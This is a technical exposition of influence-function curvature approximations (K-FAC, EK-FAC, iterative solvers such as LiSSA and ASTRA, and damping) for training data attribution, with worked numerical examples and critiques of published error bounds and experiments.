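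In the two-weight network $u=w_1w_2x$ with $w_1=w_2=x=1$, each weight is a layer, and the derivative of the output with respect to each is 1. Every entry of $G$ is therefore 1, and dropping the cross-layer entries leaves the identity matrix. This doubles the score for the output gradient $(1,1)$ from 1 to 2, because each layer's response is computed as though the other layer were fixed, and the two responses add up. In a chain of $L$ such weights, the score rises from 1 to $L$. This is the worst case for a gradient scored against itself, because the curvature of $G$ in any direction is at most $L$ times the block-diagonal curvature.

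The approximation can also make a response too small. Raising $w_1$ and lowering $w_2$ by the same amount leaves the output unchanged to first order, so $G$ has no curvature in that direction, but the block-diagonal matrix has a curvature of 1. With damping of 0.01, the approximation lowers the multiplier for this direction from 100 to 0.99, and this error grows without bound as the damping approaches zero.

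Without cross-layer terms, an influence score is a sum of one term per layer. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used this sum to report how much of the score came from each part of a language model. But the approximation's error affects these terms too. In the two-weight network, each layer would receive a score of 1, giving a total of 2, when the exact total is 1.

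### The case for ignoring them

The theory researchers cite for block-diagonal curvature concerns smaller blocks than K-FAC uses. Collobert observed in 2004 that the Hessian of a small binary classifier was nearly block-diagonal, with one block per hidden unit. He attributed this to the cross-entropy loss, which multiplies the off-diagonal blocks by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. This factor goes to zero as the model becomes confident. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*, object that the same factor multiplies the diagonal blocks and that the block-diagonal pattern appears before training.

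They prove that having many output classes is enough to produce it. Their theorems cover linear models and networks with one hidden layer, with random weights and Gaussian inputs, in the limit where the number of examples and the input dimension grow in proportion. In the output layer under cross-entropy, the blocks that link two classes shrink relative to the diagonal blocks as $1/C$, where $C$ is the number of classes. In the hidden layer, the blocks that link two units shrink as $1/\sqrt C$. The output-layer rate is easy to see. An untrained classifier gives every class a probability of about $1/C$, so the ratio of the blocks is roughly

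$$\frac{1/C^2}{(1/C)(1-1/C)}=\frac1{C-1}.$$

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, this is less than one part in 100,000. But all of these blocks lie within a single layer, and K-FAC keeps the blocks within each layer. The theorems do not cover the block that K-FAC discards, between the hidden and output layers. Dong and colleagues studied that block experimentally in a network with eight hidden units and 500 classes. Under cross-entropy, the block starts with periodic stripes that fade during training.

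The $1/(C-1)$ ratio also depends on the probabilities being nearly uniform. If a trained model splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, the entry linking them is as large in magnitude as their diagonal entries, whatever the vocabulary size. Small off-diagonal blocks also don't guarantee a small error in the inverse, because they can add up. With $C$ equal probabilities, each off-diagonal entry is $C-1$ times smaller than the diagonal one, but each row has $C-1$ of them, and together they exactly cancel the diagonal in the direction that raises all the logits equally.

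Ignoring large curvature blocks between layers doesn't necessarily cause a large error, and this is probably the better argument for K-FAC. Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, examined a partly trained digit classifier with four hidden layers of 20 units. Its Fisher matrix was not close to block-diagonal by layer, but the inverse roughly was. Their explanation is that each row of an inverse covariance matrix contains, up to scale, the coefficients for predicting one variable from all the others. The best predictors of one weight's gradient tend to be the gradients of other weights in the same layer, followed by those in adjacent layers. Keeping the inverse's blocks between adjacent layers gave a noticeably better approximation. Influence functions use the inverse, so this evidence is directly relevant, but it comes from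 one tiny network, and the inverse included damping chosen for optimization.

### K-FAC for one linear layer

A layer with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs still has a block with $(MP)^2$ entries. Let $a$ be the vector of activations entering the layer, and let $s$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to its outputs, computed with a label sampled from the model. The derivative with respect to the weight from input $j$ to output $k$ is $s_ka_j$, so the gradient of the weight matrix is the outer product $sa^\top$. Stacking its columns gives the vector $a\otimes s$. The Kronecker product $\otimes$ replaces every entry of the left-hand factor with that entry times the whole right-hand factor. The layer's block is the average outer product of these vectors:

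$$G_\ell=\mathbb E\big[(a\otimes s)(a\otimes s)^\top\big]=\mathbb E\big[aa^\top\otimes ss^\top\big]\approx\mathbb E[aa^\top]\otimes\mathbb E[ss^\top]=C_a\otimes C_s.$$

The approximation replaces the average of a product with the product of two averages. It is exact if the products of activations $a_ia_j$ are uncorrelated with the products of gradients $s_ks_l$. The approximation's inverse is $C_a^{-1}\otimes C_s^{-1}$. Applying it to a gradient, written as a $P\times M$ matrix $V$, gives $C_s^{-1}VC_a^{-1}$.

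A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, about the size found in a language model with several billion parameters, has 67 million weights. Its full block therefore has $4.5\times10^{15}$ entries, or 18 petabytes at four bytes each, while the two factors together have 285 million entries, or 1.1 gigabytes. Inverting the full block takes on the order of $(MP)^3=3\times10^{23}$ operations, whereas inverting the factors takes $M^3+P^3=4.5\times10^{12}$. Grosse and colleagues point out that the computation needed for inversion matters less for influence functions than for optimization, because one inversion can be reused for every query.

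Martens and Grosse call this a major approximation that probably won't become exact under any realistic assumptions. They express its error through the third- and fourth-order cumulants of the activations and gradients, which are zero if these variables are jointly Gaussian. In their digit classifier, the error summed over all pairs of weights in the four middle layers was 2,894, or 70% of the upper bound that the cumulants give. This confirms that the cumulants predict the error's size, but doesn't show that the error is small. The approximation is exact for a deep linear network trained with squared error. There the map from a layer's outputs to the network's outputs is the same for every example, so $s$ has the same distribution whatever the activations are.

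### Weights shared across tokens

A transformer applies the same weight matrix at every token, so the gradient for a sequence of $T$ tokens is a sum of outer products, $\sum_t a_t\otimes s_t$, and the derivation above no longer applies directly. Eschenhagen, Immer and colleagues (2023), in *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures*, distinguish two settings by where the network combines the positions. In next-token prediction, every position has its own loss term, so the "expand" version of K-FAC, which treats positions separately, is suitable. An image classifier may instead average over image patches before making a single prediction, which suits the "reduce" version. Each version is exact for deep linear networks in its own setting, so those networks are useful for checking an implementation. The tutorial *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature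 (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) relates the variants to the exact curvature matrices for this purpose.

In a real transformer, attention mixes information between positions, so the terms of the sum can be correlated. Grosse and colleagues compare two extremes. The curvature of the sum is $T$ times that of a single token if the terms are independent and average to zero, and $T^2$ times if they are identical. For 512 tokens, these factors are 512 and 262,144. Rescaling the whole block by one factor can't fix this, because the correlation probably differs between directions. They suggest that directions related to grammatical roles may be nearly independent across tokens, while directions related to a document's topic may be correlated over long distances.

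### When activations and gradients vary together

A layer with one input and one output shows the error K-FAC makes by averaging activations and gradients separately. Suppose the activation $a$ and output gradient $s$ are $(2,\,0.5)$ for half of the examples and $(0.5,\,2)$ for the other half. The weight's gradient $as$ is 1 for every example, so the true curvature is 1. But $a^2$ and $s^2$ each average 2.125, and K-FAC multiplies these averages to get 4.52. If large activations instead come with large gradients, so that the pairs are $(2,2)$ and $(0.5,\,0.5)$, K-FAC still gives 4.52, but the true curvature is 8.03.

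| Pairs (a, s) | True curvature | K-FAC | K-FAC influence ÷ exact influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5) or (0.5, 2) | 1 | 4.52 | 0.22 |
| (2, 2) or (0.5, 0.5) | 8.03 | 4.52 | 1.78 |

Without damping, K-FAC therefore understates influence by a factor of 4.5 when large activations come with small gradients, and overstates it by a factor of 1.8 when they come with large gradients. Both patterns are plausible in a trained network. Strong activations may make a prediction confident, which shrinks the sampled-label gradients. But as Hong and colleagues note, parameters that rarely activate may also rarely receive large gradients.

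When a model has several weights, errors of scale can change a ranking. Suppose a model has two such layers, one with each pattern, and a query depends equally on both weights. Training example A has a gradient of 1 on the weight in the first row of the table, and B has a gradient of 4 on the weight in the second row. Ignoring signs and the factor $1/n$, the exact scores are 1 for A and 0.50 for B. K-FAC gives 0.22 and 0.89, which reverses the order.

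### Refitting the eigenvalues with EK-FAC

EK-FAC corrects the scale by measuring the curvature in each direction directly. George, Laurent and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*, introduced it for optimization. For influence functions, it works on each layer as follows:

1. Run training inputs through the network, sample labels from its predictions, and average $aa^\top$ and $ss^\top$ to obtain $C_a$ and $C_s$.
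2. Compute the eigenvectors of both matrices, $U_a$ and $U_s$. Each pairing of an eigenvector of $C_a$ with one of $C_s$ defines a direction in the space of weights, which gives $MP$ perpendicular directions.
3. Go through the data again. Rotate each example's gradient matrix $V$ into the new basis by computing $U_s^\top VU_a$, square every entry, and average over examples. This gives a $P\times M$ table $\Lambda$ with one curvature for each direction.
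4. To apply the damped inverse to a query gradient, rotate the gradient in the same way, divide each entry by the corresponding entry of $\Lambda$ plus $\lambda$, and rotate it back.

K-FAC has the same eigenvectors as EK-FAC, but its curvature in each direction is the product of an eigenvalue of $C_a$ and an eigenvalue of $C_s$. K-FAC therefore computes all $MP$ curvatures from only $M+P$ eigenvalues, whereas EK-FAC fits each one separately. For the layer with 67 million weights, EK-FAC stores another 67 million numbers, which brings the total to 5.25 times the size of the layer. On their largest models, Grosse and colleagues saved memory by also splitting each layer into smaller diagonal blocks.

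The one-weight layer has nothing to rotate, and step 3 averages $(as)^2$. The average is 1 for the opposed pattern and 8.03 for the matched one, so EK-FAC is exact in both cases.

Grosse and colleagues also use step 3 to deal with shared weights. They compute $C_a$ and $C_s$ as though the tokens were independent, but fit $\Lambda$ to gradients summed over the whole sequence. The fitted curvatures therefore include the correlations between tokens, at least along the directions from step 2. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the method in much the same form, applying damped EK-FAC layer by layer to models that process images and text. It estimates the curvature once and reuses it for every pair of training and test examples.

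George and colleagues prove that, for the given eigenvectors, the refitted values minimize the Frobenius norm of the error, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Rotating a matrix doesn't change this norm, and in the rotated basis a diagonal matrix can match only the diagonal of $G_\ell$, which step 3 does exactly. EK-FAC is therefore never further from $G_\ell$ than K-FAC by this measure. The remaining error is the off-diagonal part of the rotated matrix.

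### Errors in the eigenvectors

Refitting the eigenvalues cannot help if the eigenvectors themselves are wrong. Take a layer with two inputs and one output. For half of the examples $a=(1,1)$ and $s^2=3$, and for the other half $a=(1,-1)$ and $s^2=1$. The true block is

$$G_\ell=\tfrac12\cdot3\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\tfrac12\cdot1\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},$$

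with curvature 3 along $(1,1)$ and 1 along $(1,-1)$. But $C_a$ is the identity, because the two kinds of input balance each other, and $s^2$ averages 2. K-FAC therefore gives a curvature of 2 in every direction. Any pair of perpendicular directions is an eigenbasis of the identity, and software will normally return the coordinate axes. Along those axes, the squared gradients also average 2, so EK-FAC changes nothing. With the diagonals $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ as its basis, it would have been exact, but nothing in $C_a$ favors them.

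This error can also reverse a ranking. For a query that depends only on the first weight, the scores without damping or the factor $1/n$ are:

| Training gradient | Exact score | K-FAC and EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| √3 · (1, 1) | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| (1, −1) | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Both methods are still wrong when $C_a$ has only one eigenbasis. Doubling the first activation, so that $a=(2,1)$ or $(2,-1)$, makes the coordinate axes the only eigenbasis. They then give curvatures of 8 and 2, while the true values are 8.61 and 1.39.

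In both versions, the fitted curvatures are closer together than the true ones. This is generally true of EK-FAC because the curvature along any direction is a weighted average of the true eigenvalues. The wrong basis therefore reduces the fitted difference between sharply and gently curved directions, and an inverse is most sensitive to the gently curved ones.

A better fit to $G_\ell$ can make the inverse less accurate. In the example with $a=(1,\pm1)$, suppose that $a$ and $s$ are both zero for a quarter of the inputs, and that $s^2$ rises to 4 and 4/3 on the rest, which keeps $G_\ell$ the same. K-FAC now gives a curvature of 1.5 in every direction, while EK-FAC still gives 2, which is closer to $G_\ell$ in Frobenius norm. But the first diagonal entry of the exact inverse is 0.667, and EK-FAC gives 0.5. K-FAC gives the exact value because the errors in its eigenvalues happen to offset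 the error in its eigenvectors. George and colleagues warn in a footnote that a better approximation of the matrix does not guarantee a better inverse-vector product.

It is less clear how far the eigenvectors are off in real networks. In a small sigmoid network trained on MNIST, George and colleagues found that gradient components were far less correlated in the Kronecker eigenbasis than in the original coordinates. But they plotted only 250 parameters of one layer and used observed labels. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in transformers, where correlations between tokens may not align with the eigenbasis, so fitting $\Lambda$ to whole sequences may still miss part of them.

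### A bound that assumes the right eigenvectors

Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, give an error bound for EK-FAC. They write the true matrix as $G=Q\Lambda_{\text{true}}Q^\top$ and its approximation as $\hat G=Q\Lambda_{\text{EK}}Q^\top$, with the same eigenvectors $Q=U_a\otimes U_s$ in both. The error in the inverse product then satisfies

$$\big\lVert(G+\lambda I)^{-1}v-(\hat G+\lambda I)^{-1}v\big\rVert\le\max_i\left|\frac1{\lambda_i+\lambda}-\frac1{\hat\lambda_i+\lambda}\right|\lVert v\rVert,$$

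where $\lambda_i$ and $\hat\lambda_i$ are the true and fitted eigenvalues. The algebra is correct, but the assumption removes nearly all of the error that the bound is supposed to measure. As George and colleagues prove, the average squared gradient along a true eigenvector is exactly the corresponding eigenvalue. If the Kronecker eigenvectors were the true ones, step 3 would therefore recover the true eigenvalues, and the right-hand side would be zero apart from sampling error. The assumption also rules out cross-layer curvature, because $Q$ is built one layer at a time.

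The inequality can fail when the eigenvectors differ. In the example with $a=(2,\pm1)$, the true eigenvalues are 8.61 and 1.39 and the fitted ones are 8 and 2. Without damping, pairing them by size gives an error bound of 0.217 for a vector of length 1, but the actual error can reach 0.282.

The bound does not support Zhu and Cangelosi's conclusion that EK-FAC's error is much smaller than that of the iterative solver LiSSA on large models. LiSSA's error can shrink with more iterations and larger batches, whereas any error from EK-FAC's eigenvectors and missing cross-layer blocks remains however much data it uses.

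A bound that does cover these errors follows from a standard identity for the difference of two inverses:

$$\big\lVert(G+\lambda I)^{-1}v-(\hat G+\lambda I)^{-1}v\big\rVert\le\frac{\lVert G-\hat G\rVert}{\lambda^2}\,\lVert v\rVert.$$

This bound requires only that both matrices are positive semidefinite, with no assumption about their eigenvectors. But with $\lambda=0.01$ it multiplies the error in the matrix by 10,000, so it guarantees little unless the damping is large or the approximation is already very close.

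## Whether more accurate curvature gives more accurate attributions

These error bounds are too loose to show how much accuracy an attribution loses when K-FAC or EK-FAC replaces the Hessian. Hong and colleagues measured this drop in accuracy by retraining. They applied the approximations one after another to networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian, and at each step recorded both the error in the matrix and the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

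### One approximation at a time

Hong and colleagues trained their networks on the 8-by-8-pixel digit images mentioned earlier and used another 179 images as queries. The networks were fully connected and used tanh activations, whose smooth curvature keeps the discarded term $R$ from vanishing within layers. They varied the training time (10, 100 or 1,000 epochs) in a network with eight hidden layers of 16 units, the depth (one, four or eight layers) after 100 epochs, and the width of a network with one hidden layer. The eight-layer network has about 3,000 parameters, so its Hessian has about ten million entries, which is small enough to compute all the eigenvalues directly.

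They used no damping, because the same $\lambda$ would distort each of the five matrices by a different amount. Instead they used a truncated pseudo-inverse, which inverts every eigenvalue larger than $10^{-4}$ in absolute value and replaces the rest with zero. Large negative eigenvalues of the Hessian therefore stay in the calculation and keep their sign. The matrix error is the measure defined earlier, based on $H\hat H^{-1}v-v$ and averaged over training gradients $v$. Even the true Hessian has some error by this measure, because truncation removes the part of each gradient that lies in nearly flat directions.

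The LDS was highest with the Hessian, followed closely by the Gauss-Newton matrix, then by its block-diagonal version, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The matrix error rose in the same order. Deeper networks had lower scores and larger errors with all five matrices, and longer training brought the five closer together. A cruder matrix scored higher than a more accurate one only once, after 10 epochs, when EK-FAC scored slightly higher than the exact block-diagonal matrix. In principle, a cruder matrix can do better if its error offsets the influence function's own errors, as in the three-point mean example.

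### Which step costs the most

Hong and colleagues also split the change from the Hessian to K-FAC into four steps. Each cell below shows a step's share of the increase in matrix error, then its share of the fall in LDS, both in percent. All the networks have layers of 16 units.

| Step | 8 layers, 10 epochs | 8 layers, 100 epochs | 8 layers, 1,000 epochs | 1 layer, 100 epochs | 4 layers, 100 epochs |
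|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 3.5 / 71.6 | 2.6 / 19.4 | 0.04 / 5.2 | 0.1 / 11.7 | 0.2 / 39.7 |
| Gauss-Newton to block-diagonal | 6.7 / 13.1 | 12.6 / 26.3 | 8.3 / 47.0 | 6.6 / 8.8 | 9.2 / 25.0 |
| Block-diagonal to EK-FAC | 29.6 / −2.3 | 26.8 / 30.4 | 50.7 / 8.7 | 28.5 / 33.8 | 38.6 / 11.7 |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2 / 17.6 | 58.1 / 24.0 | 41.0 / 39.2 | 64.8 / 45.6 | 52.0 / 23.6 |

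The LDS entries add up to 100 in every setting, so they must be shares of the total fall in LDS. They do not measure how far the LDS fell, although Hong and colleagues at one point describe the 71.6 as percentage points of LDS.

Hong and colleagues write in their abstract that the mismatch between K-FAC's eigenvalues and those of the better matrices accounts for most of the matrix error and most of the loss in attribution quality. Their figures largely support the claim about matrix error. Across all eight settings, including the three widths, the step from EK-FAC to K-FAC makes up 53% of this error on average, and more than half in five settings. But it never makes up more than 46% of the LDS loss, and it is the largest single contributor to that loss in only two settings.

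Averaged over the eight settings, K-FAC's eigenvalues account for 31% of the LDS loss, dropping the cross-layer blocks for 29%, the Gauss-Newton substitution for 24% and the step from exact blocks to EK-FAC for 15%. The Gauss-Newton substitution and dropping the cross-layer blocks together account for only 16% of the matrix error but more than half of the LDS loss. Someone who judged the approximations by matrix error alone would therefore put most of the effort into the Kronecker factors.

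Part of the discrepancy comes from the error measure. If an approximation has the right eigenvectors but the wrong curvature along one of them, $\hat s$ instead of $s$, that direction contributes $(s/\hat s-1)^2$ to the error, weighted by how much of the gradient lies along it. A curvature ten times too small contributes 81 and one ten times too large contributes 0.81, although both make the influence along that direction wrong by a factor of ten. A few underestimated curvatures can therefore dominate the total. The measure also includes errors that don't affect the LDS. Halving every curvature gives an error of 1, the same as deleting every direction, but it only doubles all the scores and leaves their ranking unchanged.

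The Gauss-Newton step has its largest share after 10 epochs, when the network still makes large errors on its training data. Hong and colleagues found that $R$, which scales with these errors, made up a much larger fraction of the Hessian early in training than late. It also grew with depth. Keeping $R$, including any negative curvature it produces, seems to have helped at this stage, even though practical methods discard it for stability. But Hong and colleagues warn of considerable uncertainty in their results for short training and deep networks, both of which apply here.

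After 1,000 epochs the cross-layer blocks account for 47% of the LDS loss, but by then the methods score so similarly that the total loss is small. At 100 epochs the blocks account for 26% of the loss in the eight-layer network, compared with 9% in the one-layer network. This is consistent with a separate measurement in which the cross-layer part of the Gauss-Newton matrix grew strongly with depth. It is also a reason for caution about large language models, which have dozens of layers.

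The shares also depend on the order of the steps. The effects of two approximations need not add up, so the share for dropping the cross-layer blocks could have been different if that step had come after the Kronecker approximation. Hong and colleagues did not vary the $10^{-4}$ threshold or test convolutional networks or transformers, where weights shared across positions are a further problem for K-FAC. The general finding that better curvature helps is therefore more certain than any one entry in the table.

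### Refitted eigenvalues in diffusion models

The diffusion-model experiments by Mlodozeniec and colleagues support the general finding in a much larger network. Refitting the eigenvalues raised the LDS with both sampled and observed labels. They conclude that a better Hessian approximation seems to lead directly to better attribution, but note that they did not measure the quality of the approximations. The claim that EK-FAC's matrix was closer to the true one is an inference from how it is built.

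The choice between the "expand" and "reduce" treatments of shared weights mattered even more than refitting the eigenvalues. "Expand" scored higher and, unlike "reduce", is exact for deep linear networks under the diffusion loss, so this result again favors the better-justified approximation. The two perform about equally well in optimization, which suggests that success in training is a poor guide to choosing a curvature matrix for attribution.

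In the same study, following the formula more closely once made the predictions worse. Mlodozeniec and colleagues wanted to predict changes in the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a bound on the log-probability that the model generates a given image. The formula requires the gradient of the ELBO as the query gradient, but the gradient of the ordinary training loss gave a higher LDS. Up to scale, both gradients are weighted sums of the same terms, one for each level of added noise. When the researchers tested the levels separately, the gradient of the loss at a high noise level often predicted changes in the loss at a lower level well, and sometimes did so better than the lower level's own gradient.

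Influence scores also too often predicted that removing a group of images would lower the loss on a generated image, when removal mostly raised it. A more accurate curvature matrix would not obviously correct either failure.

### Solving for the inverse by iteration

Unlike EK-FAC, an iterative solver can become more accurate with more computation. With damping $\lambda$, step size $\alpha$ and query gradient $v$, the LiSSA recursion becomes

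$$t_{k+1}=t_k-\alpha\big[(G+\lambda I)t_k-v\big].$$

The bracket is the residual of the linear system at $t_k$, which is zero only when $t_k = (G+\lambda I)^{-1}v$. The conjugate gradient method converges faster when the products of $G$ with a vector are exact, but it works poorly when they are noisy estimates from random batches.

The difficulty is that one step size has to serve every direction. If $\alpha$ is much larger than the reciprocal of the largest curvature, the recursion diverges, and a step small enough to be safe there makes slow progress where the loss is nearly flat. Starting from zero, after $J$ steps the solver multiplies a direction of curvature $s$ by

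$$\frac{1-\big(1-\alpha(s+\lambda)\big)^J}{s+\lambda}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{s+\lambda+1/(\alpha J)}.$$

Stopping early therefore has roughly the same effect as adding $1/(\alpha J)$ to the damping. For small steps, the right-hand side is lower than the true multiplier by less than a quarter.

Suppose the largest curvature is 8, the step size is 0.1 and the chosen damping is 0.0001. After 1,000 steps, the implicit damping is 0.01, a hundred times the chosen value. A direction with curvature 1 has converged, but one with curvature 0.001 has a multiplier of 95 instead of its converged value of 909.

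Implicit damping can make a comparison between solvers misleading. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) compares EK-FAC, LiSSA and other solvers at the same nominal damping, 0.0001. LiSSA ran for between 500 and 10,000 steps with a scaling factor of 0.001. If that factor acts as the step size, LiSSA's implicit damping would be 2 for the shortest run and 0.1 for the longest. Both are at least a thousand times the nominal value, so LiSSA and EK-FAC would be solving very different problems.

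### Using EK-FAC to speed up the solver

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, combine the two approaches. Their method, ASTRA, uses EK-FAC as a preconditioner, a rough inverse that rescales each step of an iterative solver:

1. Compute the EK-FAC approximation $P$ of the Gauss-Newton matrix once for the model.
2. Start from EK-FAC's own answer, $t_0=(P+\lambda I)^{-1}v$.
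3. Draw a random batch of training examples, estimate $G$ on it as $\tilde G_k$, and compute the remaining error $(\tilde G_k+\lambda I)t_k-v$.
4. Multiply this error by $(P+\lambda I)^{-1}$, subtract $\alpha$ times the result from $t_k$, and return to step 3.

EK-FAC estimates the curvature roughly correctly in most directions, so after rescaling, the solver converges at similar speeds along them. Errors in EK-FAC affect the solver's speed but not its final answer, because the exact solution is still the only point where the error in step 3 is zero on average.

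The layer with two inputs from the previous section shows the correction at work. Its true block has rows $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, while EK-FAC gives a curvature of 2 in every direction and reverses the ranking of two training examples. With $\alpha=1$, no damping and exact products, the scores for the query gradient $(1,0)$ are:

| Solution | Score for √3 · (1, 1) | Score for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
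| EK-FAC | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| After 1 step | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| After 2 steps | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| After 3 steps | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Exact | 0.58 | 1.00 |

One step restores the correct order, and each further step halves the remaining error in the scores.

Wang and colleagues compared the methods in seven settings: two regression datasets, three image tasks with small fully connected networks, the convolutional network ResNet-9 on 3,072 CIFAR-10 images, and GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. EK-FAC and ASTRA used the same damping within each setting, and the value ranged from 0.0009 to 0.10 across settings. Wang and colleagues retrained each model on 100 random halves of the data, with 10 seeds per half for GPT-2 and 50 or 100 in the other settings.

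Wang and colleagues found that ASTRA improved the LDS in almost every setting. A single model scored around 0.5 in many of them, and ensembling, which averages attribution scores over several separately trained models, often raised the LDS to 0.6. The improvement was largest for ResNet-9, where ensembled ASTRA scored 0.6 and EK-FAC scored 0.25. Because ensembling itself raises the LDS, this difference measures the effect of the solver alone only if the EK-FAC score also came from an ensemble.

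A large gain for a convolutional network is plausible, because K-FAC additionally assumes there that gradients at different positions in the image are uncorrelated and that activations and gradients have the same statistics at every position. The fully connected networks gained less. On FashionMNIST, most of ASTRA's advantage appeared only after ensembling. Wang and colleagues suggest that the randomness of training was the main source of error there, so a better inverse could not help much until averaging had reduced it.

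These gains can be reconciled with the finding by Bae and colleagues that solver error was a small part of the gap to retraining. They measured the error of an iterative solver, whereas EK-FAC's error comes from its assumed structure and can be much larger. The studies also measure success differently. Averaging over many seeds removes much of the noise that hides the effect of removing a single example, and the LDS ignores errors of scale. More accurate curvature can therefore still improve considerably on EK-FAC, though it may add little to a good iterative solver.

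ASTRA corrects the eigenvalues, the eigenvectors and the missing cross-layer blocks together, so its gains don't show which correction matters most. It still uses the Gauss-Newton matrix in place of the Hessian, the substitution that was most harmful after 10 epochs in the experiments by Hong and colleagues. But in both studies, moving from EK-FAC towards the exact Gauss-Newton inverse usually improved predictions of retraining.

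The improvement requires a few hundred solver steps for every query. Wang and colleagues consider this a small addition because searching for influential examples already requires a gradient for every training example. The addition is small for a large corpus, but not for most of their own datasets. On MNIST, 200 steps with batches of 256 use 51,200 examples per query, more than eight passes through the 6,144 training images. The solver must also run separately for each query, whereas several queries can share one pass over the training gradients, as they do in Mlodozeniec and colleagues' work.

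However, ASTRA needs less computation than the plain iteration. It usually converged in fewer than 200 steps, and a step size of 0.01 worked in all four settings where the researchers plotted its progress. The best step size for the plain iteration ranged from 0.01 to 1, and its LDS depended heavily on the choice.

### Damping as a filter

A more accurate solver makes the choice of damping more important, because early stopping no longer hides the directions of low curvature. The damped multiplier for a direction of curvature $s$ can be written as a product:

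$$\frac1{s+\lambda}=\frac1s\cdot\frac{s}{s+\lambda}.$$

The second factor is close to 1 when the curvature in a direction is far above the damping, one half when they are equal, and close to 0 when the curvature is far below the damping. Its sum over all directions is the effective dimension, which also determines how far random projection can compress the gradients.

An iterative solver without explicit damping has the filter $1-(1-\alpha s)^J$, and a truncated pseudo-inverse has a filter that jumps from 0 to 1 at its threshold. The table compares the damped, iterative and truncated filters, using damping of 0.01, 1,000 solver steps of size 0.1, and a truncation threshold of 0.01.

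| Curvature s | Undamped multiplier 1/s | Damping | Stopped solver | Truncation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.03 | 33 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.003 | 333 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 0.0003 | 3,333 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 |

All three filters leave sharply curved directions nearly unchanged and suppress gently curved ones. Under damping and early stopping, gently curved directions still have larger multipliers than sharply curved ones. With damping of 0.01, the multipliers are 77 for the third row and 97 for the fourth, far below their undamped values. Whether the suppression helps depends on how much information about the effects of retraining lies in the gently curved directions.

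### What directions of low curvature contribute

There is a good theoretical reason to keep low-curvature directions. Suppose moving the parameters in some direction changes the model's outputs on only 5 of 50,000 training examples. If each output changes with a slope of 1 under squared error, the average curvature in that direction is 5/50,000, or 0.0001. Only those five examples determine how the model behaves along that direction, and a query about the same rare content probably depends on them. Damping of 0.01 would multiply this part of their scores by 0.0099, removing almost all of it.

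Wang and colleagues tested how much such directions matter on MNIST and FashionMNIST. They reduced the damping to 0.0001 and used EK-FAC's eigenvectors to define five nested sets of directions, with the minimum fitted curvature falling from $10^{-1}$ in the first set to $10^{-5}$ in the last. While the solvers ran on an arbitrarily chosen query, the researchers repeatedly restricted the partial solution to each set and computed the LDS of each restricted solution.

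Restricting the solution to high-curvature directions lowered the LDS considerably. With the plain solver, those directions converged early, and the LDS kept rising as long as the solution improved in low-curvature directions. ASTRA showed the same pattern to a much smaller degree, because preconditioning lets the low-curvature directions converge sooner. Its advantage over the plain solver was also larger here than in the main experiments, which used higher damping. Better convergence in low-curvature directions explains much of the benefit of a better solver, at least in these two settings.

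The test uses EK-FAC's eigenvectors, which differ from those of the Gauss-Newton matrix. This matters less for directions with low fitted curvature. The curvature EK-FAC fits to a direction is a weighted average of the matrix's eigenvalues, none of which are negative. If that average is 0.001, eigenvectors with eigenvalues above 0.1 can have at most 1% of the weight. Apart from sampling error, the directions EK-FAC classes as low-curvature are therefore mostly made up of true low-curvature directions. But those it classes as high-curvature can also contain a good deal of low curvature, so the experiment may understate how much low-curvature directions contribute.

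The first argument for suppressing low-curvature directions is that curvature estimates contain errors. As with the discarded term $R$, an error that is negligible in a sharply curved direction can greatly change the undamped inverse in a gently curved one. Damping limits that change.

Retraining also moves the parameters little in the flattest directions, because running gradient descent for a limited number of steps suppresses movement there, much as stopping a solver early does. Undamped scores therefore predict movement that doesn't happen within the training run. Wang and colleagues derived the damping in their main experiments from an approximation of this effect, which gave 0.0052 for MNIST. Their test of curvature directions used about one-fiftieth of that damping. Because the test used only one damping value, it shows that directions down to some low curvature help, but not at what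 curvature the benefit ends.

A different problem arises when the curvature matrix is the empirical Fisher and the gradients have at least as many dimensions as there are training examples. Suppose the training gradients are linearly independent, and write the query gradient's projection onto their span as a combination of them. As the damping goes to zero, each example's score approaches $n$ times its coefficient in that combination. For near-duplicates, these coefficients can be large and opposite in sign. For example, if the training gradients are $(1,0)$ and $(1,0.1)$ and the query gradient is $(1,-0.1)$, the scores without damping are 4 and $-2$. With damping of 0.1, they are 0.97 and 0.83, which is more reasonable for two nearly identical examples.

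This may help explain what Mlodozeniec and colleagues found when they varied the damping on diffusion models. TRAK and D-TRAK, a variant with a different loss function, both use the empirical Fisher on randomly projected gradients, and they often failed entirely when the damping was too small. Influence scores based on K-FAC worked reasonably well with any sufficiently small damping. The low-curvature directions therefore did much more harm with the projected empirical Fisher than with K-FAC.

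However, that tolerance is only weak evidence that undamped scores from the exact matrix would work. EK-FAC's fitted curvatures are closer together than the true ones, so its smallest values tend to be too large, which already limits the multipliers in the flattest directions. A solver that removes EK-FAC's errors also removes this limit, and the user then has to restore it by choosing $\lambda$.

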